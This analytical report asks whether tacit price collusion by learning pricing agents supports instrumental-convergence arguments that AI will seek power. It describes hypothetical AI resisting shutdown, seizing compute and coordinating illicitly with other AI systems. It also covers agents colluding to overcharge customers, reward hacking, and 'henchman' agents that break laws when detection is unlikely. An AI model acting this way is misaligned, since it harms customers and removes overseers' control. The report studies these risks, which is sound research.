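# Does price collusion by AI agents support arguments that AI will seek power?

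## Price collusion by algorithms and the argument from power-seeking

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set and change prices. Hotels and airlines have used it for decades, and online retail has made it common. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing. Older programs follow rules that a person wrote, while newer ones learn by trial and error which prices earn the most. Researchers have also had agents built on large language models set prices. Economists and competition authorities worry that these programs may hold prices above the competitive level without being told to. Calvano and colleagues found that simulated sellers did this without communicating with each other.

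Some researchers who study the safety of advanced AI argue that sufficiently capable systems will try to gain power and resist the people who oversee them, almost whatever goal those people set. Price collusion looks at first sight like a small instance of this, since a program given an innocent goal, such as earning money for a shop, finds a harmful way to pursue it that nobody chose. Whether this resemblance is evidence for the larger claim depends on how collusion works and on exactly what the claim is.

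The principal is the person or firm an agent acts for, here usually the seller. An overseer is anyone who may monitor, correct or shut down the agent. This may be the principal, the developer or, in a wider sense, a regulator. Customers are usually third parties, which means the agent's conduct affects them but they are neither its principal nor its overseer.

### A market with two sellers

The standard model of price competition goes back to Joseph Bertrand in 1883. Two firms sell the same good, each names a price, and buyers go to the cheaper one. Each firm then has reason to go slightly below the other until the price has fallen to the cost of producing one more unit (the marginal cost). Real products are seldom so alike, and most of the work on pricing algorithms therefore uses a softer version, in which a small price cut attracts some of the rival's customers and leaves the others where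 they are. With two sellers of equal quality, the share of potential buyers who choose seller 1 is

share₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ) / [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, a is the quality of the products and a₀ the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter μ measures how different the two products are in buyers' eyes; as it approaches zero they become perfect substitutes and the market approaches Bertrand's. A seller's profit in one period is its price minus its marginal cost c, times its share.

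Calvano and colleagues used this demand function in their simulations. Later studies, including *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) and *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), kept it so that they could compare results. The 2023 paper lists the usual parameters as a = 2, c = 1, μ = 0.25 and a₀ = 0.

Two prices serve as benchmarks. At the competitive price, or Nash price, neither seller can earn more in a single period by changing only its own price. With the usual parameters, it is 1.473. The monopoly price, 1.925 with the same parameters, maximizes the two sellers' joint profit. It is finite only because customers can choose not to buy. As *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) points out, without that option total demand would not respond to price, and the best joint price would rise without limit.

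The table gives shares and profits at these prices, and also when one seller charges the monopoly price and the other undercuts it by the most profitable amount. The profits, and the threshold derived from them below, are this report's own calculations from the demand function.

| Situation | Price of seller 1 | Price of seller 2 | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 | Buyers who buy nothing |
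|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the competitive price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 6% |
| Both at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 27% |
| Seller 1 undercuts | 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.200 | 16% |

Each seller earns about 50 percent more at the monopoly price of 1.925 than at the competitive price of 1.473. Customers are worse off because the price is 31 percent higher and more than a quarter of them buy nothing. But neither seller can earn the monopoly profit by raising its price alone. If one charges 1.925 while the other stays at 1.473, the first seller's profit drops to about 0.118. If both charge 1.925, either can earn more for a period by cutting its price to about 1.66, which brings in 0.412 and leaves the other with less than it would have earned under competition. If the market opened for only one period, two sellers each maximizing their own profit would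 both charge 1.473.

Any price above the competitive benchmark counts as supracompetitive. The collusion index helps compare results across markets by placing the average price on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. In the baseline runs of *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, the average price was 1.646, an index of 0.38. Calvano and colleagues use a similar scale for profits, which gives different numbers because profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price. If both sellers charged 1.646 throughout, they would capture about 0.57 of the possible gain in profit. A figure such as "70 percent collusion" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to prices or profits.

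### How collusion can hold

Sellers who compete repeatedly have to consider future profit as well as today's, because a price cut today may change what the rival charges tomorrow. Suppose both charge the monopoly price until one undercuts the other, after which both charge the competitive price permanently. Economists call this rule a grim trigger. Let M be the profit at the monopoly price, N the profit at the competitive price, and D the profit from undercutting once. Let δ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of profit one period from now relative to the same profit today.

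A seller that keeps to the high price earns M + δM + δ²M and so on, which adds up to M/(1 − δ). A seller that undercuts earns D once and N in every later period, or D + δN/(1 − δ) in total. Keeping to the high price is at least as good when

δ ≥ (D − M)/(D − N) = (0.412 − 0.337)/(0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.4.

Calvano and colleagues also put the threshold for their baseline market at a discount factor of about 0.4, above which cooperation is worth more than undercutting. At 0.95, cooperation is worth 6.75 and undercutting 4.65, so a seller would lose by cutting its price. At 0.2, cooperation is worth 0.42 and undercutting 0.47, so the seller undercuts.

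The punishment need not last forever. If both sellers return to the competitive price for one period and then resume the high price, undercutting brings a gain of D − M now and a loss of M − N one period later, and collusion holds once the discount factor reaches about 0.65. Sellers must be more patient when the punishment is milder, but impatience is unlikely to prevent collusion in practice. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) cites a 2018 report that the average product price on Amazon changed once every ten minutes, and a firm hardly discounts profits over ten minutes. Sellers on Amazon can also look up one another's current and past prices, so a price cut does not stay hidden for long.

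Many economists define collusion as a reward-punishment scheme, a strategy that keeps prices high by making price cuts unprofitable through later retaliation. Calvano and colleagues take this definition from the economist Joseph Harrington and insist that a high price alone does not prove collusion, because sellers may also charge too much when they have failed to find their best strategy. They report that their simulated sellers did punish price cuts, for a limited time and with a gradual return to the old price. Others think the definition is too narrow. Bichler and colleagues quote Abada and co-authors, who argue that high prices harm consumers whatever strategy produced them. Bichler's group uses "algorithmic collusion" for any lasting supracompetitive outcome of learning algorithms that nobody designed to produce it. A regulator who wants to protect customers has good reason to prefer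 the wide definition. The narrow one matters more for what collusion reveals about AI systems, because a retaliatory strategy and a failure to learn suggest quite different things about the agent.

The threshold also has limits as a prediction. If sellers are patient enough, a repeated game has many equilibria (a result known as the folk theorem), and charging 1.473 forever is one of them. The calculation shows that two sellers already charging the monopoly price have no reason to change it, but it gives no reason to expect them to reach that price. The simulations were meant to investigate whether they would.

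Human sellers can reach a collusive price by talking. If they agree on a price, their collusion is explicit and they form a cartel. If they keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, by watching and responding to each other's prices, the collusion is tacit. The incentives and the threshold of 0.4 are the same in both cases, but the legal consequences differ because competition law mostly targets agreements. In *Collusion and Autonomous Pricing Agents*, Harrington attributes the evidentiary standards behind this to the fact that an outside observer cannot see a manager's strategy, but can learn from communication between managers why they price as they do. Software changes this, because the strategy is written in the program. But in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington argues that when programs choose their pricing rules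 without human intervention and end up colluding, nobody has violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American statute against agreements in restraint of trade. He proposes a way to make such conduct unlawful.

### The argument from power-seeking

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early, blunt version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. His standard example, in a 2009 talk on the paper, is a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. It can't win games once it is switched off, so if it is good enough at working out the consequences of its actions, it will try to prevent that. It will also try to get more computing power, if necessary by breaking into other machines, because that would help it win. The robot would do both to win at chess, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive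 or to own things.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis, known as instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) first argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, so people cannot count on a very intelligent system to have goals they would approve of. He then observes that some intermediate goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One such goal is self-preservation. Another is keeping one's final goals as they are, because an agent whose goals have changed will no longer work towards its present ones. If Bostrom is right, an agent would resist attempts to correct its goals for the same reason it would resist being switched off.

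Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the most careful version of the argument. He limits it to systems that have advanced abilities and make plans using a model of the world good enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people. He argues that power is useful for accomplishing objectives almost by definition, so if such a system pursues an objective that its designers did not intend, it will generally have an incentive to gain and keep power. From there, his six premises lead to the permanent disempowerment of humanity by 2070, to which he gave a probability of about 5 percent in 2021 and more than 10 percent a year later.

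The part of this reasoning that price collusion might bear on has four steps. None of the three authors lists them in exactly this way, but each relies on all of them.

1. Capable optimizers find means to their goals that nobody specified.
2. Some of these means harm people.
3. Gaining and keeping power is such a means for most goals.
4. Agents will therefore seek power against their overseers.

The first step concerns instrumental strategies in general, meaning courses of action that an agent chooses because they serve a further goal. Carlsmith gives the example of an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide and seek. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight. Because controlling objects helped them do this, they learned to take the blocks and ramps in the arena and lock them in place, and later to seize a ramp before the seekers could reach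 it. Carlsmith cautions that the setting was very simple, that it is unclear how much planning to attribute to the players, and that the designers were not trying to discourage such behavior.

An AI system can do a great deal of damage to third parties without seeking power. From here on, power-seeking means gaining or keeping control over resources and options beyond what overseers have authorized, including by resisting correction. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system has not tried to acquire computing power or to stop anyone from taking it off the grid, and Carlsmith considers it much less dangerous for that reason.

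Carlsmith lists illicit coordination with other AI systems among the forms that unintended power-seeking might take, along with hacking, self-copying and resistance to shutdown. Two pricing agents that jointly keep prices high are doing something that at least resembles such coordination. Whether it counts as unintended power-seeking depends largely on what "unintended" means and whether the firms that deployed the agents would object if they knew.

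The argument depends most on the inference from the third step, which is about usefulness, to the fourth, which is about what agents will do. The pricing example shows that an agent may not do what would benefit it. Both sellers would be better off if they both kept their price at 1.925, however impatient they are, yet a seller with a discount factor of 0.2 still undercuts. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal arguments nor the formal theorems offered for instrumental convergence justify the inference from usefulness to behavior. In a later essay, Carlsmith concedes that he had left the idea too vague. He now says we should expect an agent to seek power only if planning drives its behavior, it cares about outcomes far enough ahead for the power to be useful, and the attempt is worthwhile overall, once the agent has weighed the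 chance of failure, its aversion to the steps along the way and how well it could do by behaving itself. A seller's decision whether to undercut has the same structure, and in both cases the choice depends on the alternatives as well as the payoff from success.

### When an observation supports a step

When an argument has this many steps, evidence that fits the general picture can seem to confirm all of it. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, avoids this by dividing Carlsmith's argument into separate claims, such as that some systems will be goal-directed or that some will know whether they are in training. Price collusion should also be assessed against each step separately. An observation supports a step only if it is more likely when that step is true than when it is false.

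By elementary probability theory, the odds on a claim after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the probability of the observation if the claim is true and divided by its probability if the claim is false. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose someone gives even odds that two pricing programs are running a reward-punishment scheme, then learns that their average price is 1.65. Such a price has a probability of 0.8 if the scheme exists and 0.6 if it does not, because programs that have learned badly often end up with high prices too. The odds move from 1 to 1.33, which is a probability of 57 percent. Next, an experimenter forces one program to cut its price for a single period, and the other responds with a sharp cut before both prices climb back. If that response has a probability of 0.9 under a scheme and 0.1 otherwise, the odds rise to 12, or 92 percent, so the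 response is stronger evidence of a scheme than the high price, even though the high price is more striking.

To apply the rule, we need to know what could explain the collusion if the step were false, and there is more than one possibility. The agents may have found a harmful strategy unprompted, as the argument from power-seeking would lead us to expect. But they may instead be engaged in faithful maximization, which means pursuing the objective that the principal set and wants pursued, while customers pay more. Or the high prices may be a side effect of imperfect learning rather than the result of any real strategy. All three explanations can fit the same average price, so the useful observations are those on which their predictions differ.

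How much an observation can add also depends on how confident someone was beforehand. Few people who have followed machine learning doubt that optimizers sometimes find means nobody specified. Someone who is 95 percent confident of this, and then sees an observation twice as likely if it is true as if it is false, moves to 97 percent. Equally strong evidence for a claim held at 10 percent would raise it to 18 percent. But an observation that is twice as likely if optimizers find unexpected means may be no more likely if they resist their overseers than if they don't, in which case it is not evidence that they resist.

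## The case that collusion shows optimizers finding harmful strategies unprompted

The best evidence for this reading comes from simulations, because an experimenter who builds the sellers can rule out that someone asked for high prices or wrote a rule that produces them. Either could explain high prices set by a real shop's software. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, each program was rewarded only for its own profit and started with no knowledge of demand, costs or its rival. If such programs arrive at a strategy for keeping prices high, the strategy must have come from the learning process.

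### How Q-learning works

The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favors the actions that brought higher rewards. In the simplest version, the program keeps a table with a row for each state, or situation it can be in, and a column for each action it can take. The number in each cell, called the Q-value, estimates the total profit the program will earn, now and later, if it takes that action in that state and chooses as well as it can afterwards.

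In the market of Calvano and colleagues, an action is one of 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43 (just below the competitive price) to 1.97 (just above the monopoly price). The state is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous period. With 225 states and 15 actions, each seller's table has 3,375 cells. A seller keeps no record of earlier periods beyond their effect on the numbers in its table.

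Every period follows the same steps. The seller looks up the row for the last pair of prices, s, and usually picks the price p with the highest Q-value in that row. It receives its profit π, and the prices that both sellers have just charged become the new state, s′. The seller then updates a single cell, the one it has just used:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × highest Q-value in row s′]

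The expression in square brackets is a new estimate of the choice's value, where δ is the discount factor (0.95 here). The learning rate α, 0.15 in the main experiment, determines how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

The term for the new state brings later consequences into the table. Suppose both sellers have just charged the monopoly price, and seller 1's table values continuing at 6.75, which is correct if the high price lasts forever. Undercutting has a slightly higher value, 6.80, so the seller cuts its price to about 1.66 and earns 0.412 instead of 0.337. Suppose the highest value in the row for the new state is only 6.0, because the rival has usually responded to such cuts with a cut of its own. The new estimate is then 0.412 + 0.95 × 6.0 = 6.11, which pulls the value of undercutting down from 6.80 to 6.70. The high price now has the higher value in the table. (The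 6.80 and the 6.0 are invented.) The program has only lowered one number, and it has no concept of a rival or of punishment.

Sometimes the seller ignores its table and picks a price at random, because it can't correct a mistaken estimate of a price it never tries. The probability of a random choice in period t is e^(−βt), with β = 0.000004 in the main experiment, so it falls to about two thirds after 100,000 periods and about 2 percent after a million. A seller visits each cell about 20 times on average through random choices alone.

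Under mild conditions, a single Q-learner in an unchanging environment is certain to find the best strategy. That guarantee doesn't hold when two Q-learners compete on price, because the best price for each depends on what the other has learned so far. Nobody could therefore work out in advance what prices the sellers would end up charging.

### What the simulated sellers learned

Calvano and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times. They stopped a run once the price that each table favored in every state had not changed for 100,000 periods, which happened in nearly all runs. In the main experiment, the sellers earned 85 percent of the extra profit they would gain by moving from the competitive to the monopoly price. This corresponds to a price of about 1.77 if both charge the same. The average gain stayed between 70 and 90 percent across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration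 rate.

More sellers made collusion harder, as theory predicts, but did not end it. The average gain was 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four. Part of the drop is probably due to poorer learning, because with four sellers the table grows to more than 750,000 cells. When three sellers explored more, the gain rose to nearly 75 percent. By comparison, early laboratory experiments with people often found tacit collusion between two sellers, rarely among three and almost never among four, although some later experiments found more collusion. Random entry and exit by another firm hindered the programs most, but they still kept a little under 60 percent of the gain.

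To check whether the high profits reflected a failure to learn, Calvano and colleagues computed the best response to each seller's final strategy. In about half of the runs in the main experiment, both sellers were playing a best response in the situations that arose, and the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2 percent.

They also removed the conditions that make collusion worthwhile. Sellers without any memory of past prices cannot retaliate, and their prices came out close to the competitive level. With a discount factor of 0.35, just below the threshold of about 0.4, the gain was only 16 percent, and the coarse price grid could account for most of that. (It rose slightly again at still lower discount factors. The authors think this is because the discount factor also affects how fast the table changes.)

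The most direct test was a forced price cut. Once the sellers' strategies had settled, the experimenters made one seller undercut the other for a single period, then let it return to its learned strategy. The other seller, which followed its learned strategy throughout, cut its price in the next period. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. For example, when both had been charging 1.78, the other seller cut its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, however large the forced cut had been. Undercutting lowered the first seller's discounted profits by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. The sellers never learned the grim trigger, a strategy that punishes a price cut permanently. While they were still making random price cuts, it would have trapped both of them at low prices.

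After a small forced price cut, both sellers cut further before they recovered, which we would not expect if prices were simply drifting back to their earlier level. Sellers also earned more in the settings where they retaliated more harshly, with a correlation of 0.76. Researchers still dispute whether this amounts to a reward-punishment scheme. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) reproduce the pattern but argue that the retaliation does not make the most profitable deviations unprofitable.

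The experiment's design helped the sellers somewhat. The lowest price they could choose was close to the competitive one, and when the experimenters allowed prices down to just below marginal cost, the gain fell but stayed above 60 percent. Learning was also very slow, taking 850,000 periods at one typical setting, or 16 years if prices change every ten minutes.

Prices began to rise long before learning was complete, and a firm could train its software in a simulation first. But much of what a seller had learned was specific to its partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired sellers from different runs, the profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

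### Sellers who take turns

In these experiments, both sellers set their prices simultaneously and responded to both previous prices. Klein found in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021) that collusion requires neither condition. Klein's sellers take turns, and a seller's state is just the rival's current price. They offer identical goods, so the cheaper seller gets all the customers. The basic version, detailed in Klein's 2020 working paper, has seven possible prices between 0 and 1, so the whole table has 49 cells. Production costs nothing, and a price of 0.5 maximizes joint profit.

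In 667 of 1,000 runs, the sellers reached a collusive equilibrium, meaning they earned more than under competition and neither could have done better given the other's strategy. In 241 of these runs, they earned the maximum joint profit. Klein then forced one seller to cut its price in those 241 runs. Prices spiralled down for a few periods and returned to 0.5, and the seller that had made the cut lost money overall.

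With 25 possible prices instead of seven, hardly any runs ended in equilibrium. The sellers undercut each other in small steps until one of them jumped back to a high price and the process restarted, a pattern economists call an Edgeworth cycle. In any given run, the same seller always made the jump, at its own expense. Average profits were still above the competitive benchmark, but that seller could have earned more with a different strategy. The cycles therefore support the claim that optimizers find good means to their goals less strongly than the stable prices do.

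### Petrol stations in Germany

Real sellers face changing costs and demand, so the simulations don't show whether anything similar happens in actual markets. The main field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened afterwards. Many stations adopted a product from a2i Systems, according to Harrington (2024).

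There is no public record of which stations used such software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in behavior. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a summary with the same title. The researchers measured how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to competitors and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

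Stations that buy software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their profits. The researchers therefore used how widely a station's brand had adopted the software to predict whether the station itself would, assuming that headquarters may subsidize the software for reasons unrelated to local conditions. With this method, they estimate that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent.

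Adoption had a much larger effect on stations with competitors than on local monopolies. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40 percent compared with markets where none had. Klein cites an earlier version of the study, in which the increase was 28 percent when both stations in a two-station market adopted. If the software had only helped stations predict demand, a single adopter should have gained as well. Where all stations had adopted, they also became more likely to cut their prices immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

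This is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but it reveals little about how. The researchers could observe prices but not strategies, and they couldn't make one station cut its price to see how the others would respond. They also don't know which program each station used. If competing stations bought the same one, its supplier may have coordinated their prices, which is known as hub-and-spoke collusion. The immediate price cuts could reflect learned retaliation or a price-matching rule that somebody wrote by hand. Klein notes that margins rose gradually, which fits software that was learning, but also managers adjusting their settings. The field data therefore can't establish that nobody specified the strategy, the most important point for the comparison with power-seeking. Clark and Ershov also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any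 of the companies involved.

### From collusion to instrumental strategies

Calvano and colleagues, Klein, and Clark and Ershov all draw their conclusions for competition policy. The Language Log blog post *More on algorithmic culture* draws a broader lesson, citing the work of Calvano and colleagues as one of several cases in which interacting agents produce socially bad results that nobody programmed. Its author expects agents to move into other kinds of crime. The post does not mention power-seeking, so the argument below, which connects collusion to power-seeking, is a reconstruction.

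In the strongest form of this argument, sellers that each had only a table of 3,375 numbers and no model of the market still learned to behave in ways that economists associate with cartels. If trial and error can produce this, a system that can plan should find many more strategies of this kind, including some that its designers would not recognize.

The first step of the argument that AI will seek power is that capable optimizers find means nobody specified. Learned retaliation is strong evidence for this step, because nobody specified the strategy, and retaliation would be very surprising if optimizers used only the means their designers had in mind. The evidence is limited, however, because the experimenters did specify every available action. They left open only how a seller would combine the 15 permitted prices over time.

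The harm to customers supports the second step, that some of these means harm people. By an estimate from the demand function, a price of 1.77 makes customers lose about 0.26 per potential buyer in each period compared with the competitive price, while the two sellers together gain only 0.19. The sellers' reward does not count customers' losses, so the learning process did not discourage harming them.

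High prices also recur across different algorithms. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) lists studies that found them among Q-learners, simpler programs that only track how well each price has done, and language-model agents, although some of the language models in Lee's own experiments did not collude. The third step, instrumental convergence, is that agents with different goals adopt the same means because gaining and keeping power is useful for most goals. These sellers are different algorithms with the same goal, profit, so their similar behavior doesn't show this. If their goal were to serve as many customers as possible, they would charge the lowest price they could. Money is useful for almost any goal, so an agent that wanted it for some other purpose would plausibly have the same reason to collude. But that argument relies on the general usefulness of money, and the simulations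 add no support for it because profit is the final goal in them.

The sellers give up profit now for profit later, which is their most interesting feature for the argument. A seller at the monopoly price could earn about 22 percent more this period by undercutting its rival. If it keeps its price high because of what the rival would do next, the high price is an instrumental strategy. Thorstad considers it unjustified to infer that agents will do something from the fact that it is useful to them. In these simulations, however, the sellers' behavior followed usefulness fairly closely. They colluded when they were patient and had a memory, and largely stopped when collusion could no longer be profitable. A defender of the argument can fairly cite this as a case in which optimizers adopted a strategy because it was useful, although nobody had pointed them to it.

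But the sellers learned to collude under easier conditions than the planning systems in Carlsmith's argument would face. The sellers could try every price in every situation many times, and a failed attempt cost them only a little profit. The planning systems would have to foresee the benefits of resisting their overseers without having tried it, and a failed attempt might lead the overseers to shut them down or retrain them. The simulations also contain no overseer to resist, so they are not direct evidence for the fourth step.

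## The case that colluding agents faithfully serve their firms

Unlike the simulated sellers, a real pricing program works for a firm, which can look at the results and switch it off. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington imagines the managers of two competing firms each handing pricing over to a learning program in the hope of higher profits. Neither understands the program or knows that the other has done the same, and one plans to watch the results for a few months before deciding whether to keep it. Profits seem slightly lower at first. Then prices and profits rise, and both managers are so pleased that they keep the programs.

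On this account, colluding agents obey their firms and faithfully maximize the objective they were given. The firms wanted profit, made profit the measure of success, and got it. Customers, who had no say in that objective, bear the loss.

If colluding agents faithfully serve their firms, that would weaken the link between collusion and power-seeking. Carlsmith derives the incentive to gain power from an objective that the designers did not intend. A program that maximizes profit for a firm that wants profit has the intended objective, so its behavior is poor evidence of what a system with an unintended objective would do.

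### Failing a principal and harming others

In reward hacking, by contrast, a system raises its measured score in a way its principal does not want. Suppose a shop's software records an order as profit when the customer places it and never deducts refunds. A program that sets the shop's prices could learn to steer customers towards products that most of them return. Its score would rise while the shop lost money. A manager who discovered this would correct the score, whereas Harrington's managers would have no such reason to intervene if they learned why their profits had risen.

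Whether a program fails its principal and whether it harms customers are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers are possible.

| What the pricing program does | Does the firm get what it wants? | Are customers worse off? |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts a price that was too high and wins more sales | Yes | No |
| Misjudges demand and charges far too little | No | No |
| Steers customers towards goods they send back | No | Yes |
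| Holds the monopoly price together with a rival's program | Yes | Yes |

Researchers call an AI system intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano for the term and treats the principal's intent as the most basic thing a system could be aligned to. Because the definition concerns what the system is trying to do, a program that misjudges demand can still be aligned with its firm. The definition also doesn't require the principal to want anything good. The paper quotes the example of a dictator who uses perfect alignment techniques to build systems that help him crush dissent. Those systems would be aligned with him even though they would be terrible for everyone else. Two pricing programs that keep prices high for their firms are a much milder case of systems serving their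 principals at other people's expense.

The term fits some pricing agents better than others. It is a stretch to say that a Q-learner's table of 3,375 numbers is trying to do something for a firm. We can safely claim only that its reward matches what the firm wants. A language model can read an instruction and reason about what its writer meant, so it makes more sense to ask what such an agent is trying to do.

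Colluding programs do not always serve their firms well. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) show in *Learning to Charge More* that learning firms can lock in high prices because they never learn that undercutting their rivals would earn them more. But such a firm still earns more than it would under competition, and its manager may see nothing to complain about.

### A human manager in the same position

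The managers of two petrol stations on the same road can keep prices high without ever speaking. If each notices that the other matches every price cut within the hour, both may stop cutting their prices. Drivers on that road then pay more than they would if the two stations competed.

The owner would probably think the manager was good at her job. People who disapproved of the high price would blame the owner as much as her, and few would take it as a sign that she was likely to embezzle money or refuse to leave if the owner dismissed her. A manager who would do those things has the same reason to leave the price alone as one who wouldn't, so the price doesn't help us tell them apart. It would be different if she kept the price up after the owner told her to lower it.

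Unlike a pricing program rewarded only for profit, she would presumably refuse to phone the other station to agree on a price, even if doing so would earn more, because she knows that it is illegal and that the owner would not want it.

### Do firms want only profit?

This difference is the basis of a serious objection. Firms want to obey the law and protect their reputations as well as make money, so profit is only a proxy for what they want. Someone who tells an employee to earn as much as possible does not mean that fraud is acceptable, and both of them know it. If a program raises profit by colluding, and the firm would reject that method if it understood it, then the program is reward hacking. It has improved its score at the expense of something the firm cares about but forgot to measure.

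American law partly supports this view of what firms want. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an agent has a duty to follow its principal's instructions only if they are lawful. States allow people to form corporations only for lawful purposes, and directors who intentionally cause a company to break the law breach their duty of good faith. So we can reasonably say that a company does not want illegal profits, even if a particular manager does. The objection therefore succeeds if collusion between pricing programs is illegal.

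### Why tacit collusion is generally lawful

Courts now read Section 1 of the 1890 Sherman Act as a ban on agreements between competitors to limit competition. Harrington describes a sequence in which communication leads to collusion, and collusion leads to prices above the competitive level. He writes that "collusion is legal" and that only the process of agreeing to it is illegal. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court said that it is "not in itself unlawful" for firms to keep prices high simply by recognizing their shared interests. The petrol station manager is in the position Judge Richard Posner described in 2010, when he wrote that a firm may raise its price expecting competitors to follow, as long as it does not communicate with them about it.

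Judges tolerate such pricing without approving of it. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, wrote in 1988 that it was undesirable but that a workable remedy was nearly impossible to devise, because a court can hardly order a firm to set its prices without considering how competitors will react. Such pricing is also difficult to prove. If two petrol stations raise their prices by the same amount on the same day, one may have invited the other to follow, or the price of crude oil may have gone up.

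Harrington argues that two learning programs are even further from an illegal agreement than two managers who collude without communicating. He assumes that the programs use only ordinary market data, such as past prices and sales, and send each other no messages, so there is no overt act of communication of the kind courts look for. The managers who adopted the programs also have no mutual understanding, because each did so independently and did not foresee that the programs would collude.

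A company is liable for its employees, even those who break its rules. Harrington thinks that holding it liable for its software in the same way would require the programs themselves to have reached an understanding. He doubts that they could, and draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols. A program might coordinate prices with just as little understanding. Harrington acknowledges that the thought experiment has critics, but he expects that even if they are right, courts would be reluctant to find a meeting of minds between two programs.

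His conclusion probably doesn't depend on Searle, or on the managers' ignorance. Managers today can read the research on algorithmic collusion and may well foresee what their programs will do. But if they don't communicate with their rivals, they seem to be in the same position as the petrol station manager. The US Department of Justice took a similar view in 2017, when it said that firms which independently adopt the same or similar pricing algorithms are unlikely to face antitrust liability, even if this makes their prices more interdependent. Some lawyers disagreed at the time, arguing that programmers can build in compliance with the Sherman Act. Harrington replies that a program already complies if it doesn't communicate in ways that would be illegal for people.

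All of this describes American law in 2018. Bichler and colleagues note in 2026 that some states have started to regulate pricing algorithms, especially those that competitors use jointly. Shared software is an easier target because an investigator can point to it as a link between the firms, whereas the two managers in Harrington's story have no connection. European law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements, but Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, still finds gaps in it where self-learning programs coordinate prices without human input. Some jurisdictions also have laws against excessive prices, however firms arrive at them, so a firm can't assume that its software's pricing will be lawful everywhere.

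### What is left of the objection

Where tacit collusion is lawful, a firm that wants as much profit as the law allows has no legal reason to object when its program colludes. The risk to its reputation is also limited, because customers see only two shops with similar prices and can't easily tell that anything is wrong. Some principals would still object. A shop owned by its customers, for example, has no interest in overcharging them, so a colluding program would serve it badly. But that objection doesn't show that a program colluding for an ordinary firm has gone against the firm's wishes.

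The program's behavior matches the firm's interests partly by coincidence, since a program with no information about the law would have colluded just as readily if collusion were a crime. Harrington proposes to ban certain pricing algorithms, such as those that punish a competitor for charging a low price. Investigators would read the program's code or, where that is uninformative, feed it data and observe what prices it sets. It is difficult to define a ban that covers collusive programs but spares those that respond to competitors for legitimate reasons. If a legislature adopted such a ban, a program that had served its firm well would expose it to prosecution, even though the program itself had not changed. A good employee would stop colluding when the firm's lawyers explained the new rule, but the program would continue until somebody changed its reward or replaced it.

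The objection is stronger against agents that agree on prices by exchanging messages, as language models can. But people dispute whether the instructions in one simulated vending business permitted such agreements.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

One response is to build agents with a limit like the petrol station manager's. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents should serve their principals loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They contrast these law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so benefits their principal on balance.

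Unlike a law-following agent, a henchman obeys the law only when the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because it would be foolish to get caught over something so minor. In the two-seller market, each seller earns 0.114 more per period when both charge the monopoly price instead of the competitive one. If collusion were illegal and the authorities had a 1 percent chance of detecting it in any period (an invented figure), a henchman would collude unless the fine exceeded 11.4, or about 51 periods of competitive profit.

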